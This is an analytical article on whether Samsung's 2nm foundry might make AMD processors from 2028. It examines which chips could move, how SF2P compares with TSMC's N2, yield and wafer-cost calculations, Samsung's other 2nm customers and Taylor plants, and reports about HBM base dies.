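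Commentators have mostly suggested the I/O die as the part Samsung would make. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, wrote that AMD was exploring Samsung's 4nm process for the I/O dies of its Zen 6 generation, and PC Gamer listed the I/O die as one of two likely candidates. PC Gamer argued that an I/O die contains many analogue circuits, which shrink little on a newer process, so AMD doesn't need to pay for the most advanced one. Google may be planning a similar division of work. TrendForce cited a South Korean report that TSMC would keep the main computing die of a future Google AI chip while Samsung concentrated on supporting chips and packaging.

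The I/O die is not especially easy to move, because engineers have to redraw by hand the same circuits that make it a good fit for an older process. More importantly, moving it would do little to ease the shortage. AMD makes its current desktop I/O dies, and probably Venice's, on TSMC's 6nm process. Giving them to Samsung would free 6nm wafers, but AMD's customers are competing for 2nm wafers.

Moving the core chiplet would address the shortage directly. The chiplet also has fewer kinds of outside connection than the I/O die, so AMD would have less analogue work to redo. PC Gamer imagined two types of Zen 6 core chiplet, with TSMC making the best ones for EPYC servers and Samsung making cheaper, slightly slower ones for Ryzen desktops. The 2028 date makes the Zen 6 version less likely, because AMD will be introducing Zen 7 by then, but the same split would work as well for Zen 7.

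Its drawback is that AMD could no longer shift chiplets freely from desktops to servers if Samsung's chiplets were too slow or power-hungry for EPYC. AMD would still gain TSMC chiplets for servers, because desktops would need fewer of them. Packaging could also be difficult. The newest packages join dies through fine, closely spaced connections, and whoever assembles them needs detailed information about both dies. If TSMC did the assembly, AMD would be asking TSMC to help a competitor win some of TSMC's business.

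### A different product for each foundry

The cheapest way to use two foundries is to have each make different products. AMD would pay for one layout per chip, as it does now, and nobody would expect a Samsung-made laptop processor to match a TSMC-made server processor. But if Samsung ran late or had poor yield, TSMC could not make the chip without a new layout, and AMD would have to keep selling an older one in the meantime.

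Nvidia split its products this way in 2020. TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's data-centre processor, on a 7nm process. Samsung made the GeForce RTX 30 graphics chips, also of the Ampere generation, on a version of its 8nm process. Nvidia had tried a smaller split in 2016, when Samsung made the smallest graphics chips in a family and TSMC made the larger ones. Both times Nvidia kept its most expensive chip at TSMC. The RTX 30 cards sold very well despite drawing a lot of power, but Nvidia returned to TSMC for the next generation in 2022. A customer can use Samsung for one generation and leave, which limits AMD's risk and makes the order less valuable to Samsung.

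Tesla plans the same division after AI5. Mujtaba reports in *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* that Samsung is to make AI6 and TSMC a faster successor called AI6.5. Tesla paid for two versions of AI5 and evidently doesn't intend to do so regularly.

PC Gamer's other candidate was low-end laptop chips with built-in graphics, made on Samsung's 4nm process. These don't need the newest technology, and TSMC's 4nm lines may stay busy with Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. PC Gamer also suggested that price could matter more than capacity. Expensive memory has depressed PC sales, so AMD has reason to look for a cheaper way to make processors if Samsung will undercut TSMC.

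But many budget processors are older designs under new names, as PC Gamer itself notes. They are cheap largely because AMD has already paid for the layout and masks. Moving one to Samsung would mean paying for both again on a chip with a thin margin, so the saving on each wafer would have to be large.

A new mainstream notebook processor makes more sense. AMD has to lay it out for some process anyway, and it sells in large enough numbers to spread the cost. Such a chip is usually one fairly small die, so poor yield would hurt it less, and it would need no chiplet from TSMC. It would also match Nikkei's "some future CPUs" and the notebook CPU in the Daishin note, although neither source connected the two. AMD's main worry would be power use, because laptop buyers notice when a chip drains the battery. Qualcomm's largest reported gain after leaving Samsung was in power use.

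## July to December 2026: Samsung's 2nm yield, plants and other customers

Whether AMD could sell such a notebook chip depends on how much power chips made with Samsung's 2nm process use and how many working dies each wafer yields. Reports about the yield became more encouraging in the second half of 2026, and Samsung announced 2nm business with other companies. None of this involved an AMD processor, but it affects what AMD would be buying and whether Samsung would have capacity for the order.

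### SF2P and N2 compared

TSMC publishes its own speed, power and density figures for N2. The SF2P figures come from *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relayed a South Korean report. Wafer prices for both foundries are estimates, because customers negotiate them privately.

| | SF2P | N2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12% faster than SF2 | 10–15% faster than N3E | press report for SF2P, TSMC for N2 |
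| Power | 25% less than SF2 | 25–30% less than N3E | press report for SF2P, TSMC for N2 |
| Area or density | 8% less area than SF2 | about 15% denser than N3E | press report for SF2P, TSMC for N2 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | about 250 million | 313 million | outside estimates |
| Price of a wafer | about $20,000 (for SF2) | about $30,000 | press reports |

N3E is a version of TSMC's 3nm process. The two sets of gains look similar, but they have different starting points. If SF2 is worse than N3E, SF2P can improve on SF2 by as much as N2 improved on N3E and still be worse than N2. A designer can also normally run a circuit faster or lower its voltage to save power, but can't get the full benefit of both.

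In some tests outside South Korea, the Exynos 2600 phone processor, which is made on SF2, used more power than Qualcomm's newest Snapdragon for the same tasks, according to 鲍. TSMC makes that Snapdragon at 3nm, so the result suggests that SF2 started out no more efficient than TSMC's previous generation. But the two chips also have different processor cores, so their designs may explain some of the difference. Samsung put a copper part in the Exynos package to spread heat, which helps cool the chip but doesn't reduce the power it draws.

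In December 2025, PC Gamer's *AMD is allegedly sizing up Samsung's new 2 nm node* similarly described SF2P as generally thought inferior to N2 but possibly competitive with TSMC's 3nm processes. In June 2026, TechNews' *三星 2 奈米仍落後台積電 N2P，Exynos 2700 以新散熱技術補強性能* reported market talk that Samsung's 2nm process still trailed N2P, an improved version of N2, on power, performance and area. These are opinions and hearsay, but they agree with the Exynos tests.

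The density estimates come from TechInsights, which in February 2025 put N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimetre and SF2 at 231 million. Shrinking SF2's circuits by 8% would raise its figure to about 250 million, so N2 would still fit about a quarter more transistors into the same area. Both estimates are for the foundries' most compact cells. AMD uses larger, faster cells in the quickest parts of its processors, where the gap may differ.

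鲍 reports that an N2 wafer costs 50% more than a 3nm one and that TSMC gives no discounts, even to large customers. The $20,000 price for a Samsung wafer comes from press reports in autumn 2025, which Samsung has not confirmed.

TSMC's A16 may also be a better comparison than N2 for a chip that AMD would sell in 2028. A16 is a more advanced process that TSMC should be using by then, and PC Gamer cites a possible price of $45,000 a wafer for it. Samsung has moved its 1.4nm process to 2029, so its best offer in 2028 would still be a version of 2nm. Compared with A16, that would probably give AMD a bigger discount but also a bigger gap in performance.

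### The yield reports

Neither foundry publishes yield percentages for its 2nm process. Chosun Biz published the fullest account of Samsung's yield on 28 September 2026, citing industry insiders. According to 鲍, who relayed the report, SF2's yield was about 30% in mid-2025, in the fifties in January 2026, about 55% in August and close to 60% by late September. The first product on SF2 was the Exynos 2600, which Samsung makes at Hwaseong, south of Seoul. The figures therefore probably refer to that chip, although the report gave them for the process as a whole.

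Other figures from 2026 fit this account only roughly. On 13 July Nam mentioned a market assumption that Samsung's 2nm yield had passed 60%, which was premature if Chosun Biz is right about August. On 19 August Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* put the yield near 55%, too low for Samsung to make its newest chips at a profit. TecStudio's *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026), published on 29 November, repeats an earlier estimate of 60%. None of these three reports links its figure to a particular chip.

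TSMC said that volume production of N2 had started with good yield but gave no number. In July 2025, analysts at the brokerage KeyBanc had estimated the yield at about 65%, also without naming a chip. Their estimate is 14 months older than Samsung's "close to 60%" and predates volume production. Yields normally rise during the first year of production, so TSMC's lead in late 2026 was probably more than five percentage points.

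The Chosun Biz figures are for SF2, but AMD would use SF2P, which Samsung aimed to start mass-producing by the end of 2026, according to 鲍. A second version of a process keeps most of the machines and steps of the first, so SF2P's yield shouldn't have to start again from 30%. But any change to the transistors or wiring can introduce new defects, so AMD would need results from its own test chips before relying on the SF2 figure.

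### What a yield of 60% means

The simplest formula for yield is Y = exp(−A × D). Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre.

The formula gives the chance that a die has no defects. A die has A × D defects on average. If it is divided into 1,000 equal squares, each square has a chance of A × D / 1,000 of containing a defect. The die works only if every square has no defects. The chance of that is (1 − A × D / 1,000) raised to the power of 1,000, which is very close to exp(−A × D).

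Suppose a foundry gets a 60% yield on a 1 cm² die. Then exp(−D) = 0.6, which makes D about 0.51. A 2 cm² die on the same process works only if both halves do, so its yield is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A 4 cm² die would have a yield of about 13%. A 60% yield would therefore be excellent for a very large chip and poor for a tiny one, and a buyer can't learn much from the figure without knowing the die size.

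Recent high-end phone processors have mostly measured between 1 and 1.4 cm². If the 60% yield applies to a 1 cm² chip, a core chiplet of the same size would also have a 60% yield. If it applies to a 1.4 cm² chip, D is about 0.36, and the yield for a 1 cm² chiplet would be 69%.

Samsung's progress is easier to judge than its current level, because the chip's area cancels out of the comparison if all the Chosun Biz figures are for the same chip. A rise in yield from 30% to 60% then means that the defect density fell by about 58%. The last step, from 55% to 60%, means a fall of about 15%.

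The formula assumes that defects land at random. Real defects tend to cluster, so one die may get several while its neighbours get none, and yields for large dies are somewhat higher than the formula predicts. AMD can also use a chiplet with one faulty core by switching off that core and selling the processor as a cheaper model.

A die can be free of defects but too slow or power-hungry to sell. According to 鲍, once the yield had steadied, Samsung moved engineers to work on keeping heat and power use consistent from chip to chip, which it could then use as evidence in technical talks with large customers. This consistency may matter as much to AMD as a few more points of yield, because server processors run all day.

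### What the difference costs

A 300 mm wafer holds about 640 complete dies of 1 cm². If the defect density D were 0.1 per cm² at TSMC and 0.5 at Samsung, TSMC would get about 579 working dies from each wafer and Samsung about 388. Both densities are assumptions, though 0.5 is close to what a 60% yield implies for a die of this size.

In the earlier example, a site with 100,000 accelerators and 100,000 Venice processors needed 800,000 core chiplets. If each measured 1 cm², TSMC would need about 1,380 wafers to make them and Samsung about 2,060. To match TSMC's cost per working chiplet, Samsung would have to charge a third less than TSMC per wafer.

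Samsung's reported wafer price is also a third lower than TSMC's. A chiplet would cost about $52 from either company, based on 579 working dies from a $30,000 TSMC wafer and 388 from a $20,000 Samsung wafer. If those prices are right, Samsung's discount would cover its lower yield in this example but would leave nothing to pay for AMD's second layout or to make up for a slower chip.

Lower density would make Samsung's position worse. If the same chiplet took up 1.25 cm² on SF2P, only about 506 would fit on a wafer. Each would also be more likely to contain a defect, so about 271 would work. Samsung would then have to charge less than half of TSMC's price. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because memory fills much of a core chiplet, and memory has shrunk much less than other circuits in recent processes.

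However, AMD would be buying chips made at Samsung's 2028 yield, which could be much higher. If Samsung reduced D to 0.25 by then, about 498 of the 640 smaller dies would work. A 14% discount would then be enough to match TSMC, assuming TSMC's D stayed at 0.1.

A buyer short of chips may accept worse terms than these. If Samsung gave no discount and charged $30,000 a wafer, each 1 cm² chiplet would cost AMD about $77 instead of $52, adding about $200 to the cost of a processor with eight of them. The extra $200 would still be worth paying if TSMC had no wafers left, since each processor would be an extra sale.

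Higher power use could cost AMD's customers about as much. If the Samsung version of a 500-watt server processor drew 10% more power, the extra 50 watts would total about 2,190 kilowatt-hours over five years of constant work. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $175. A data centre with a fixed power supply would lose more, because it could run fewer processors. Customers would expect AMD to lower its price accordingly, even if Samsung's yield improved.

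### Tesla and Broadcom

On Samsung's second-quarter earnings call in July, Sukchae Kang, an executive vice president in the foundry business, said he expected its 2nm project wins to more than double in 2026 (Chen (2026), in *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks*). A project can be a large AI chip or a small component, so the number of wins doesn't indicate how many wafers Samsung will sell.

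Tesla's order is the firmest of the large ones. Its $16.5 billion contract for AI6 chips averages about $2 billion a year through 2033, or roughly 15% of the foundry's annual revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. That is enough work to keep only part of a factory busy.

Tom's Hardware reported that Tesla's AI6 chip had slipped by about six months because of a delayed engineering run on Samsung's 2nm line, which pushed volume production towards late 2027. Samsung is further along with AI5, the Tesla chip that TSMC also makes. In September, Design & Reuse's *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD and Optimus* relayed a claim that prototype production had begun in Texas. The claim came from a social media account that follows Tesla, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the July tape-out.

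The agreement with Broadcom has a stated value about twelve times as large. Samsung announced on 25 July that it was worth more than $200 billion through 2030 and would focus on 2nm and later processes. It also covers memory for Broadcom's AI accelerators, and Samsung expected it to extend to advanced packaging (Kim (2026), in *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*).

Wafers alone are unlikely to account for the $200 billion. Over five years, that averages $40 billion a year, about three times the foundry's annual revenue from all customers at the second-quarter rate. Samsung plans for its first Texas plant to process 50,000 wafers a month. Even if Broadcom bought every one at $20,000 each, they would bring in $12 billion a year. Either memory must make up a large part of the total, or Samsung must be counting on plants it has not yet fully equipped.

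Much of the foundry work also appears tentative. Five days after the announcement, Kang told analysts that Samsung was "in talks" with Broadcom and other major customers on multiple projects. In October, Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, still described Broadcom's 2nm orders as "potential". Samsung made the announcement during the South Korean president's visit to Silicon Valley, for which companies had arranged several technology deals.

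The companies most likely agreed on a framework and an expected total, under which Broadcom will order individual 2nm chips as its own customers settle on designs. This should eventually become clearer, because South Korean disclosure rules require a stock-exchange filing for any binding order above about $5.7 billion.

### Faraday, Anthropic, Google and Amazon

In late October, Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint* that Samsung had won a 2nm order from Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs custom chips for other firms. Faraday is small compared with Tesla or Broadcom, but its order is interesting mainly because it extends Samsung's 2nm process from phones to cloud AI and high-performance computing, where AMD's server processors compete.

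There is much less evidence for the reported order from Anthropic. In July the South Korean outlet NewsWorks cited an insider who said that Samsung's foundry had decided to make Anthropic's AI chips. *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) shows that the rest of the outlet's case was an inference. Anthropic had named Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as infrastructure partners in a funding announcement, and only Samsung has a foundry that can make processors, so industry sources concluded that it was likely to win the work. But Anthropic may have wanted all three companies for memory. Samsung told Nam that it does not comment on its customers.

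In June, *TSMC만으론 부족했나…구글, 삼성전자 2나노 검토說* (박, 2026) relayed a report by the American news site The Information that Google was in talks with Samsung about producing a 2nm I/O die. The die was for Icefish, a future version of Google's AI accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Separate reports in November concerned Google's Axion 3 server processor and Amazon's Graviton 6.

According to TecStudio, both server processors are due in the second half of 2027, but Samsung would not receive volume orders until 2028, after further work on its process. TSMC would therefore make the first batches, with Samsung as a second source.

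The report also cited a link through Cadence, a design-software company that works with Samsung on advanced processes. Cadence had confirmed that Amazon's chip division was using its tools for the next Graviton. This is weak support, because Cadence also works with TSMC, and most designers of advanced chips use software from Cadence or its main rival, Synopsys.

Samsung's own statements are firmer but less specific. With its third-quarter results on 29 October, it reported new 2nm orders, including some from hyperscale customers for high-performance computing (Baburajan (2026), in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*). Those customers could include Amazon and Google, which are both hyperscalers, but Lee reported on 2 December that the two companies were still considering Samsung. Either the orders came from other companies, or the journalists' sources were out of date.

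Headlines have often presented talks with Samsung as orders. In June, TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* reported that Samsung had won Nvidia, Tesla and Qualcomm as clients, but its summary of the Nikkei report covered companies, including AMD, that had either placed orders or were negotiating. In May, the Daishin analysts had estimated that Samsung had won an order for a Qualcomm phone processor. A September headline in Design & Reuse described Samsung and Qualcomm as reopening 2nm talks, which suggests that they had not reached a deal in the spring.

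### The first Taylor plant

Samsung intends to make Tesla's chips at its first plant in Taylor, Texas. The whole campus, with two chip plants, a packaging facility and a research centre, would cost around $44 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The American government reduced its planned grant from as much as $6.4 billion to as much as $4.745 billion when Samsung cut back the project. Texas added about $250 million.

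Construction stalled in 2024 and for part of 2025, reportedly because yield was poor and no customer had committed. The Tesla contract gave the plant a committed customer, and in April 2026 Samsung held a ceremony to mark the arrival of the first machines. It aimed to begin trial production by the end of the year and mass production in 2027, building up to 50,000 wafers a month. When it reported its third-quarter results, Samsung still expected the plant to support the foundry's growth in 2027.

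The plant is due to run SF2P+, a third version of Samsung's 2nm process, but the reported AMD deal is for SF2P. AMD could design for SF2P+ if it wanted chips from Texas, or it could buy SF2P wafers made in South Korea.

AMD also cannot assume that Taylor will match the yield of Samsung's South Korean factories. Samsung's engineers can copy the settings they developed at Hwaseong, but small differences in machines, chemicals and local water can cause new defects. They then have to trace these one at a time, with a workforce less experienced with the process. Liang argued in October that Taylor's yield and its ability to keep output stable would decide whether Samsung delivered AI5 on schedule and turned its large orders into a wider recovery. Until Taylor has made chips in volume, the 60% figure applies at most to wafers from South Korea.

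### The foundry's losses

*Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that the foundry had lost billions of dollars a year since 2022. By June 2026 forecasters expected a profit in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than they had previously forecast. In July Samsung said a return to profit was possible in the near term. A few days later, *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported that the foundry's factories could run at nearly full capacity in the second half of the year, after a long period in which idle machines had reduced earnings.

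On 29 October Samsung reported that the foundry's revenue and profitability had improved in the third quarter. It credited HBM base dies, sales of chips made on newer processes and new orders, and forecast double-digit revenue growth for the fourth quarter. Samsung publishes no separate profit figure for the foundry, and "improved profitability" can also mean a smaller loss, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the June forecast.

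Samsung had sounded similarly positive a year earlier. In October 2025 it announced record foundry orders and much narrower losses, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025). But Park Yuak of Kiwoom Securities estimated the foundry's loss for the following quarter at 448 billion won.

Samsung can easily afford such losses while memory prices stay high. The division that includes its foundry and memory businesses made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baburajan. A quarterly loss of 448 billion won would be about 0.4% of that. Samsung is therefore unlikely to abandon 2nm for lack of money and leave AMD without its second foundry.

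The Taylor plant will probably raise the foundry's costs before it raises profits. Once the plant starts operating, Samsung must begin recording depreciation on its buildings and machines, even if most of the machines are barely used. 鲍 reports a common view in the market that the foundry's break-even point depends on how full Taylor is. Samsung therefore still has reason to want customers for 2027 and 2028, even if its existing factories are busy.

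### Whether the other orders help AMD

Other customers' chips can make Samsung's process safer for AMD to use. Making more wafers gives Samsung's engineers more chances to find the causes of defects. More customers also give suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks more reason to support the process. Chips for cloud AI are particularly useful because, like AMD's server processors, they run hot for long periods.

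But much of this evidence will arrive late. To sell a chip in 2028, AMD would need to tape it out by about the middle of 2027, before Samsung expects to make Tesla's chips in volume. AMD would therefore have to do most of the design work, and perhaps pay for the masks, before it could see how a large customer's chip fared in mass production. If it waited for those results, its chip would probably slip to 2029.

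Wafers might not be scarce. If AMD ordered 10 million notebook dies a year, each of 1 cm², and Samsung got 388 working dies from a wafer, the order would take about 25,800 wafers a year. That is about 2,150 a month, or just over 4% of the output planned for the first Taylor plant. The 100,000-accelerator site in the earlier example would need 2,060 wafers, little more than a day of the plant's planned output.

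Samsung's engineers may be harder to get. In July, *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was considering paying an outside company to do some or all of the layout work on Google's I/O die, because demand for 2nm was stretching its own staff. AMD has its own layout engineers, so it would need less help than many customers, but it would still depend on Samsung to correct transistor models, run test wafers and find out why early dies failed. If Amazon and Google also went ahead with server processors for 2028, they would need the same help at the same time.

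The biggest uncertainty is how much of the Broadcom agreement becomes wafer orders. If Broadcom spent a quarter of the $200 billion on 2nm wafers, that would be $10 billion a year. At $20,000 per wafer, that would buy almost 42,000 wafers a month, most of what the first Taylor plant is meant to produce. AMD would then compete for capacity at Samsung much as it does at TSMC. Samsung would have little reason to offer a discount, and less need to use its memory to win foundry orders from AMD.

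## October to December 2026: where AMD and Samsung stand

Lisa Su returned to Seoul in October 2026, seven months after AMD and Samsung signed their memorandum. On 7 October she spent three hours and 16 minutes at a Samsung office with Jun Young-hyun, the head of its chip division. She left without announcing a foundry order, which a stock analyst had forecast the day before. In November a South Korean newspaper reported a different kind of order, for the base dies in memory stacks. As of 5 December 2026, neither company has announced a contract for Samsung to make AMD processors.

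### Three hours at Samsung

Su reached Samsung at 4:44 pm, having already seen South Korean officials, 13 local AI companies and the head of SK Hynix that day, and appeared at an AMD event for gamers. 권 and 황 remarked that she gave Samsung more time than SK Hynix, but the time at Samsung included dinner.

Kim Jae-june, who looks after Samsung's memory customers, and Cho Sang-yeon, who runs the chip division's US business, met Su in the lobby. Han Jin-man, the head of the foundry, and Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's chairman, reportedly did not attend the dinner. Su had met both Han and Lee in March (고, 2026, *리사 수, 전영현과 전격 회동···HBM·파운드리 협력 넓히나*).

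The guest list suggests that memory was the main subject. It is only weak evidence that foundry talks had stalled, because Jun oversees both memory and the foundry, and Han may have joined the meeting before dinner. But Han would probably have stayed for dinner if the companies had been about to sign a foundry contract.

Su told reporters very little. On her way in, she said she would discuss a "broader partnership" and that AMD had many partners at Samsung (황, 2026, *AMD 리사 수, 전영현과 재회…삼성전자와 AI 반도체 협력 논의*). When a reporter asked whether she would see the chairman, she answered, "Too much information", according to 고. As she left, another reporter asked about progress on foundry work, and she replied, "We have a very broad partnership overall" (권, 2026, *젠슨 황 이어 리사 수도 한국行…두 AI 거물이 찾는 것은*).

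She was more forthcoming about physical AI, which controls robots and other machines, and said the two companies would work together in many areas. The subject was topical because AMD had agreed on 28 September to buy World Labs, an American company that develops AI models of three-dimensional space, for about $8.2 billion. She could have given the same foundry answer whether she was in a confidential negotiation or had nothing to report.

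The coverage that followed was more restrained than in May. 권 and 황 wrote that AMD's use of Samsung's foundry was not yet settled. Tom's Hardware relayed a Chosun Biz report that Su had come to secure more HBM, and summed up the supposed bargain as "Order more chips at Samsung Foundry, get more HBM4 stacks". On 9 October, SamMobile published *AMD continues to evaluate a chipmaking partnership with Samsung* (Farooqui, 2026), a more cautious headline than Farooqui's earlier articles about a deal being near would have suggested.

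### AMD's investment in its suppliers

While it talked to Samsung, AMD was also expanding its supply chain in Taiwan, where it has announced more than $10 billion of investments to speed up the building of AI systems. The partners quoted in the announcement include the substrate makers Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, which both connect the investment with growth in advanced packaging.

AMD needs substrates whichever foundry makes the die, so the investment isn't evidence against a Samsung order. But it makes TSMC more convenient, because AMD will have more packaging capacity near TSMC's factories, run by companies that already handle TSMC's chips. If Samsung made the dies in South Korea or Texas, AMD would have to ship them to Taiwan or arrange separate packaging.

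### The Eugene roadmap

On 6 October, the day before Su's meeting, Son In-jun of the brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities presented a roadmap of customers for Samsung's 2nm process at a chip industry seminar held at the Korea Exchange. The roadmap listed AMD's gaming graphics chips and its notebook and server processors for the first half of 2028.

This is an analyst's forecast, and neither company has confirmed any of it. Son argued that TSMC would struggle to handle all the orders for its newest processes as demand for AI chips grew. He also considered AMD and Samsung close partners because Samsung had supplied AMD with HBM when SK Hynix was concentrating on Nvidia. These are reasons for AMD to consider Samsung, but they aren't evidence that it has chosen Samsung for three kinds of chip.

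The roadmap is also weak as independent evidence. Almost four months earlier, TrendForce and other outlets had relayed Nikkei Asia's report of talks about AMD processors from 2028, and the Daishin analysts had mentioned a notebook processor in May. An analyst could have compiled most of the AMD entry from published reports. Son may have had his own industry sources, but the fact that his list matches the earlier stories doesn't establish that.

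For the same period, Son expected Samsung to make the fourth generation of the LPU, an AI chip designed by Groq, an American company whose technology and key staff Nvidia has acquired. That entry is better supported than the one for AMD because Samsung already makes the current version, the Groq3 LPU, on its 4nm process, according to *Samsung Electronics says it has sites for 11 semiconductor fabs in US* (Lee, 2026). Nvidia would move an existing product to a newer process at the same foundry, whereas AMD would bring its processors to Samsung for the first time in this generation of technology.

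The gaming graphics chips were the new part of the AMD forecast. Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's RTX 30 series, so there is a precedent. Running a little hotter than planned is also less of a problem for a gaming card than for a server processor, because few gamers run their cards all day.

Die size could be an obstacle. Suppose a large gaming chip measures 3 cm². At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the density assumed earlier for Samsung, only about 22% of the dies would work. If Samsung halved the defect density by 2028, the yield would be about 47%. Over the same period, the yield of a smaller 1.5 cm² graphics chip would rise from 47% to 69%. AMD could improve on these figures by switching off faulty units among a graphics chip's many computing units. Even so, Samsung would be better suited to the smaller chips in the range.

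The date is demanding for all three products. Even if volume production took only 12 months from tape-out, AMD would have to tape out by June 2027 to reach volume in the first half of 2028. It would need at least two separate layouts, one for graphics and one for processors, and probably three unless the notebook and server processors shared a core chiplet. AMD can afford three layouts. At an assumed $250 million each, they would cost $750 million, less than 5% of the revenue it expected for the fourth quarter of 2026. Finding enough engineers at both companies to bring up three chips at once on an unfamiliar process would be harder, and a staggered introduction seems more likely than the roadmap's single date.

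Son's financial forecast was more cautious. He estimated that Samsung's foundry had still lost money in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of the cost of starting up the first Taylor plant. He forecast that it would become profitable in the fourth quarter of 2027, earlier than he expected AMD's chips to enter production. The recovery he forecast therefore doesn't depend on AMD, although 권 points out that orders from AMD would help keep Samsung's factories full.

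### The report about a second Taylor plant

On 3 November, *Maeil Business Newspaper*, a South Korean daily, reported, citing industry sources, that Samsung plans to make HBM base dies for AMD at its second plant in Taylor, Texas. AMD would account for most of the plant's planned output, and Samsung would also make base dies there for Nvidia. As Wang noted, Samsung has not confirmed orders from either customer.

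Retellings again went further. TecStudio's *Samsung Foundry fecha acordo com AMD para produzir base de chips HBM* (2026) said in its headline that Samsung had closed the deal. It also said AMD would get nearly all the capacity of a plant with 2.7 million square feet (about 250,000 square metres) of space.

Samsung has broken ground on the plant, according to Lee. It would open in about 2029 if construction takes the two to three years that TSMC allows for building a plant. The first Taylor plant took longer, with construction getting under way in 2022 and mass production planned for 2027. At that pace, the second plant would start around 2031. Either date would be too late for the AMD processors that Nikkei and Son expect in 2028 and for the HBM4 in AMD's current accelerators. The plant's base dies would go into a later generation of memory, so a binding order for specific dies seems unlikely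 this early. A plan for dividing the plant's capacity seems more plausible.

### What a base die does

To read data from an HBM stack, an accelerator sends a request across a short, dense set of wires to the base die at the bottom. Circuits there receive the request and pass it up through vertical copper connections in the stack. The memory die that holds the data sends it back down, and the base die sends it on to the accelerator. The base die also contains circuits for testing the stack and for replacing some faulty connections with spares.

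For years memory makers produced base dies on the same kind of process as the memory above them. Those processes are good at making dense, cheap memory cells, but their logic transistors are slow and they provide few layers of wiring. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. At the industry-standard 8 gigabits per second per connection, about 2 terabytes pass through the base die every second. Samsung therefore moved the HBM4 base die to its 4nm logic process, and the Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Surpasses Turnaround* described this as one way Samsung set its memory apart from competitors'.

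Newer transistors use less power. If a better process saved one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, for every bit that passes through the base die, a stack moving about 16.4 trillion bits a second would use about 16.4 watts less. An accelerator with 12 stacks would save nearly 200 watts. This would also reduce the heat that has to escape from the base die upwards through the memory dies, which work less reliably when hot.

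A more advanced process also leaves room on the base die for extra functions. An accelerator normally contains the memory controllers, the circuits that schedule reads and writes. A customer can ask for a custom base die that takes over some of that work, then use the freed space on the accelerator for computing. This makes the base die more like a processor and gives the customer a reason to care who manufactures it.

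### Why this would not be a processor order

For a standard base die, the foundry's customer is Samsung's memory division, which designs the die, has the foundry make it, stacks memory on top and sells AMD the finished product. AMD pays the foundry only indirectly, through the price of the memory. An order for a custom base die would be closer to an ordinary foundry order, since AMD would specify or design some of the circuits. Sources could describe either arrangement as "base dies for AMD".

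AMD also takes on much less work and risk with the memory than with a processor. Samsung lays out a standard base die and pays for the masks. If the memory is late, AMD can try to buy more from SK Hynix or Micron, but nobody else could quickly supply a processor laid out only for Samsung's process.

Base dies would not give AMD any more 2nm processors. The 4nm process used for HBM4 base dies has finFET transistors, so success with it would be little evidence of how well Samsung can make the gate-all-around transistors in its 2nm process. The report would be more relevant to processors if the base dies moved to 2nm by the time the plant opened.

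The reported volume looks too high for AMD's present business. AMD plans about 3 gigawatts of systems for 2027. If each accelerator and its share of the other equipment drew 2 kilowatts, that would be 1.5 million accelerators, which would need 18 million base dies at 12 stacks each. A wafer might yield 400 working base dies, so Samsung would have to process 45,000 wafers over the year, or 3,750 a month. If the second Taylor plant matched the 50,000 wafers a month planned for the first, AMD's 2027 needs would fill 7.5% of it and would have to grow almost sevenfold to fill half.

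AMD's base dies could not fill most of a full-sized plant unless AMD grows a great deal by 2030, future accelerators use more stacks, or Samsung equips only part of the building at first, all of which are possible.

### Samsung as a customer of TSMC

Samsung's foundry may not make every base die even for Samsung's own memory. *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, September 2026) described growing competition for this work. Samsung was reportedly going to use TSMC alongside its own foundry, and SK Hynix was reportedly considering Intel as well as TSMC. Micron had confirmed that TSMC would make its next-generation base die.

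A month later, Shaik (2026) wrote in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* that Nvidia had asked for custom base dies made on TSMC's 3nm process for its version of HBM4E, the successor to HBM4. Samsung, which normally makes its own base dies, had reportedly agreed.

The reports about Nvidia and Taylor could both be correct, because Samsung could make standard or later-generation dies for Nvidia in Texas while TSMC makes the custom HBM4E dies. But the Nvidia report weakens the idea that Samsung can insist on foundry work in return for memory. If that report is correct, Nvidia is getting Samsung's memory on terms that let Samsung's main competitor do some of the manufacturing. Nvidia buys far more memory than AMD and can bargain harder, but AMD could ask for the same terms.

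TSMC's 3nm process was short of capacity in 2026, and each wafer used for base dies is one fewer for processors or accelerators. If AMD wanted custom base dies at 3nm or below, making them at Samsung would leave more TSMC capacity for chips that are harder to move to another foundry. AMD could therefore have good reason to use Samsung's foundry for base dies even if Samsung never made its processors.

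### The position in December

On the third-quarter earnings call in October, Sukchae Kang of Samsung's foundry business said that the expansion of advanced capacity was "not keeping up with actual demand growth". According to Lee, Samsung was considering more plants to meet demand for 2nm chips for AI and high-performance computing. Executives have reason to stress demand when speaking to investors, but Kang's remark fits the reports of nearly full factories in the summer.

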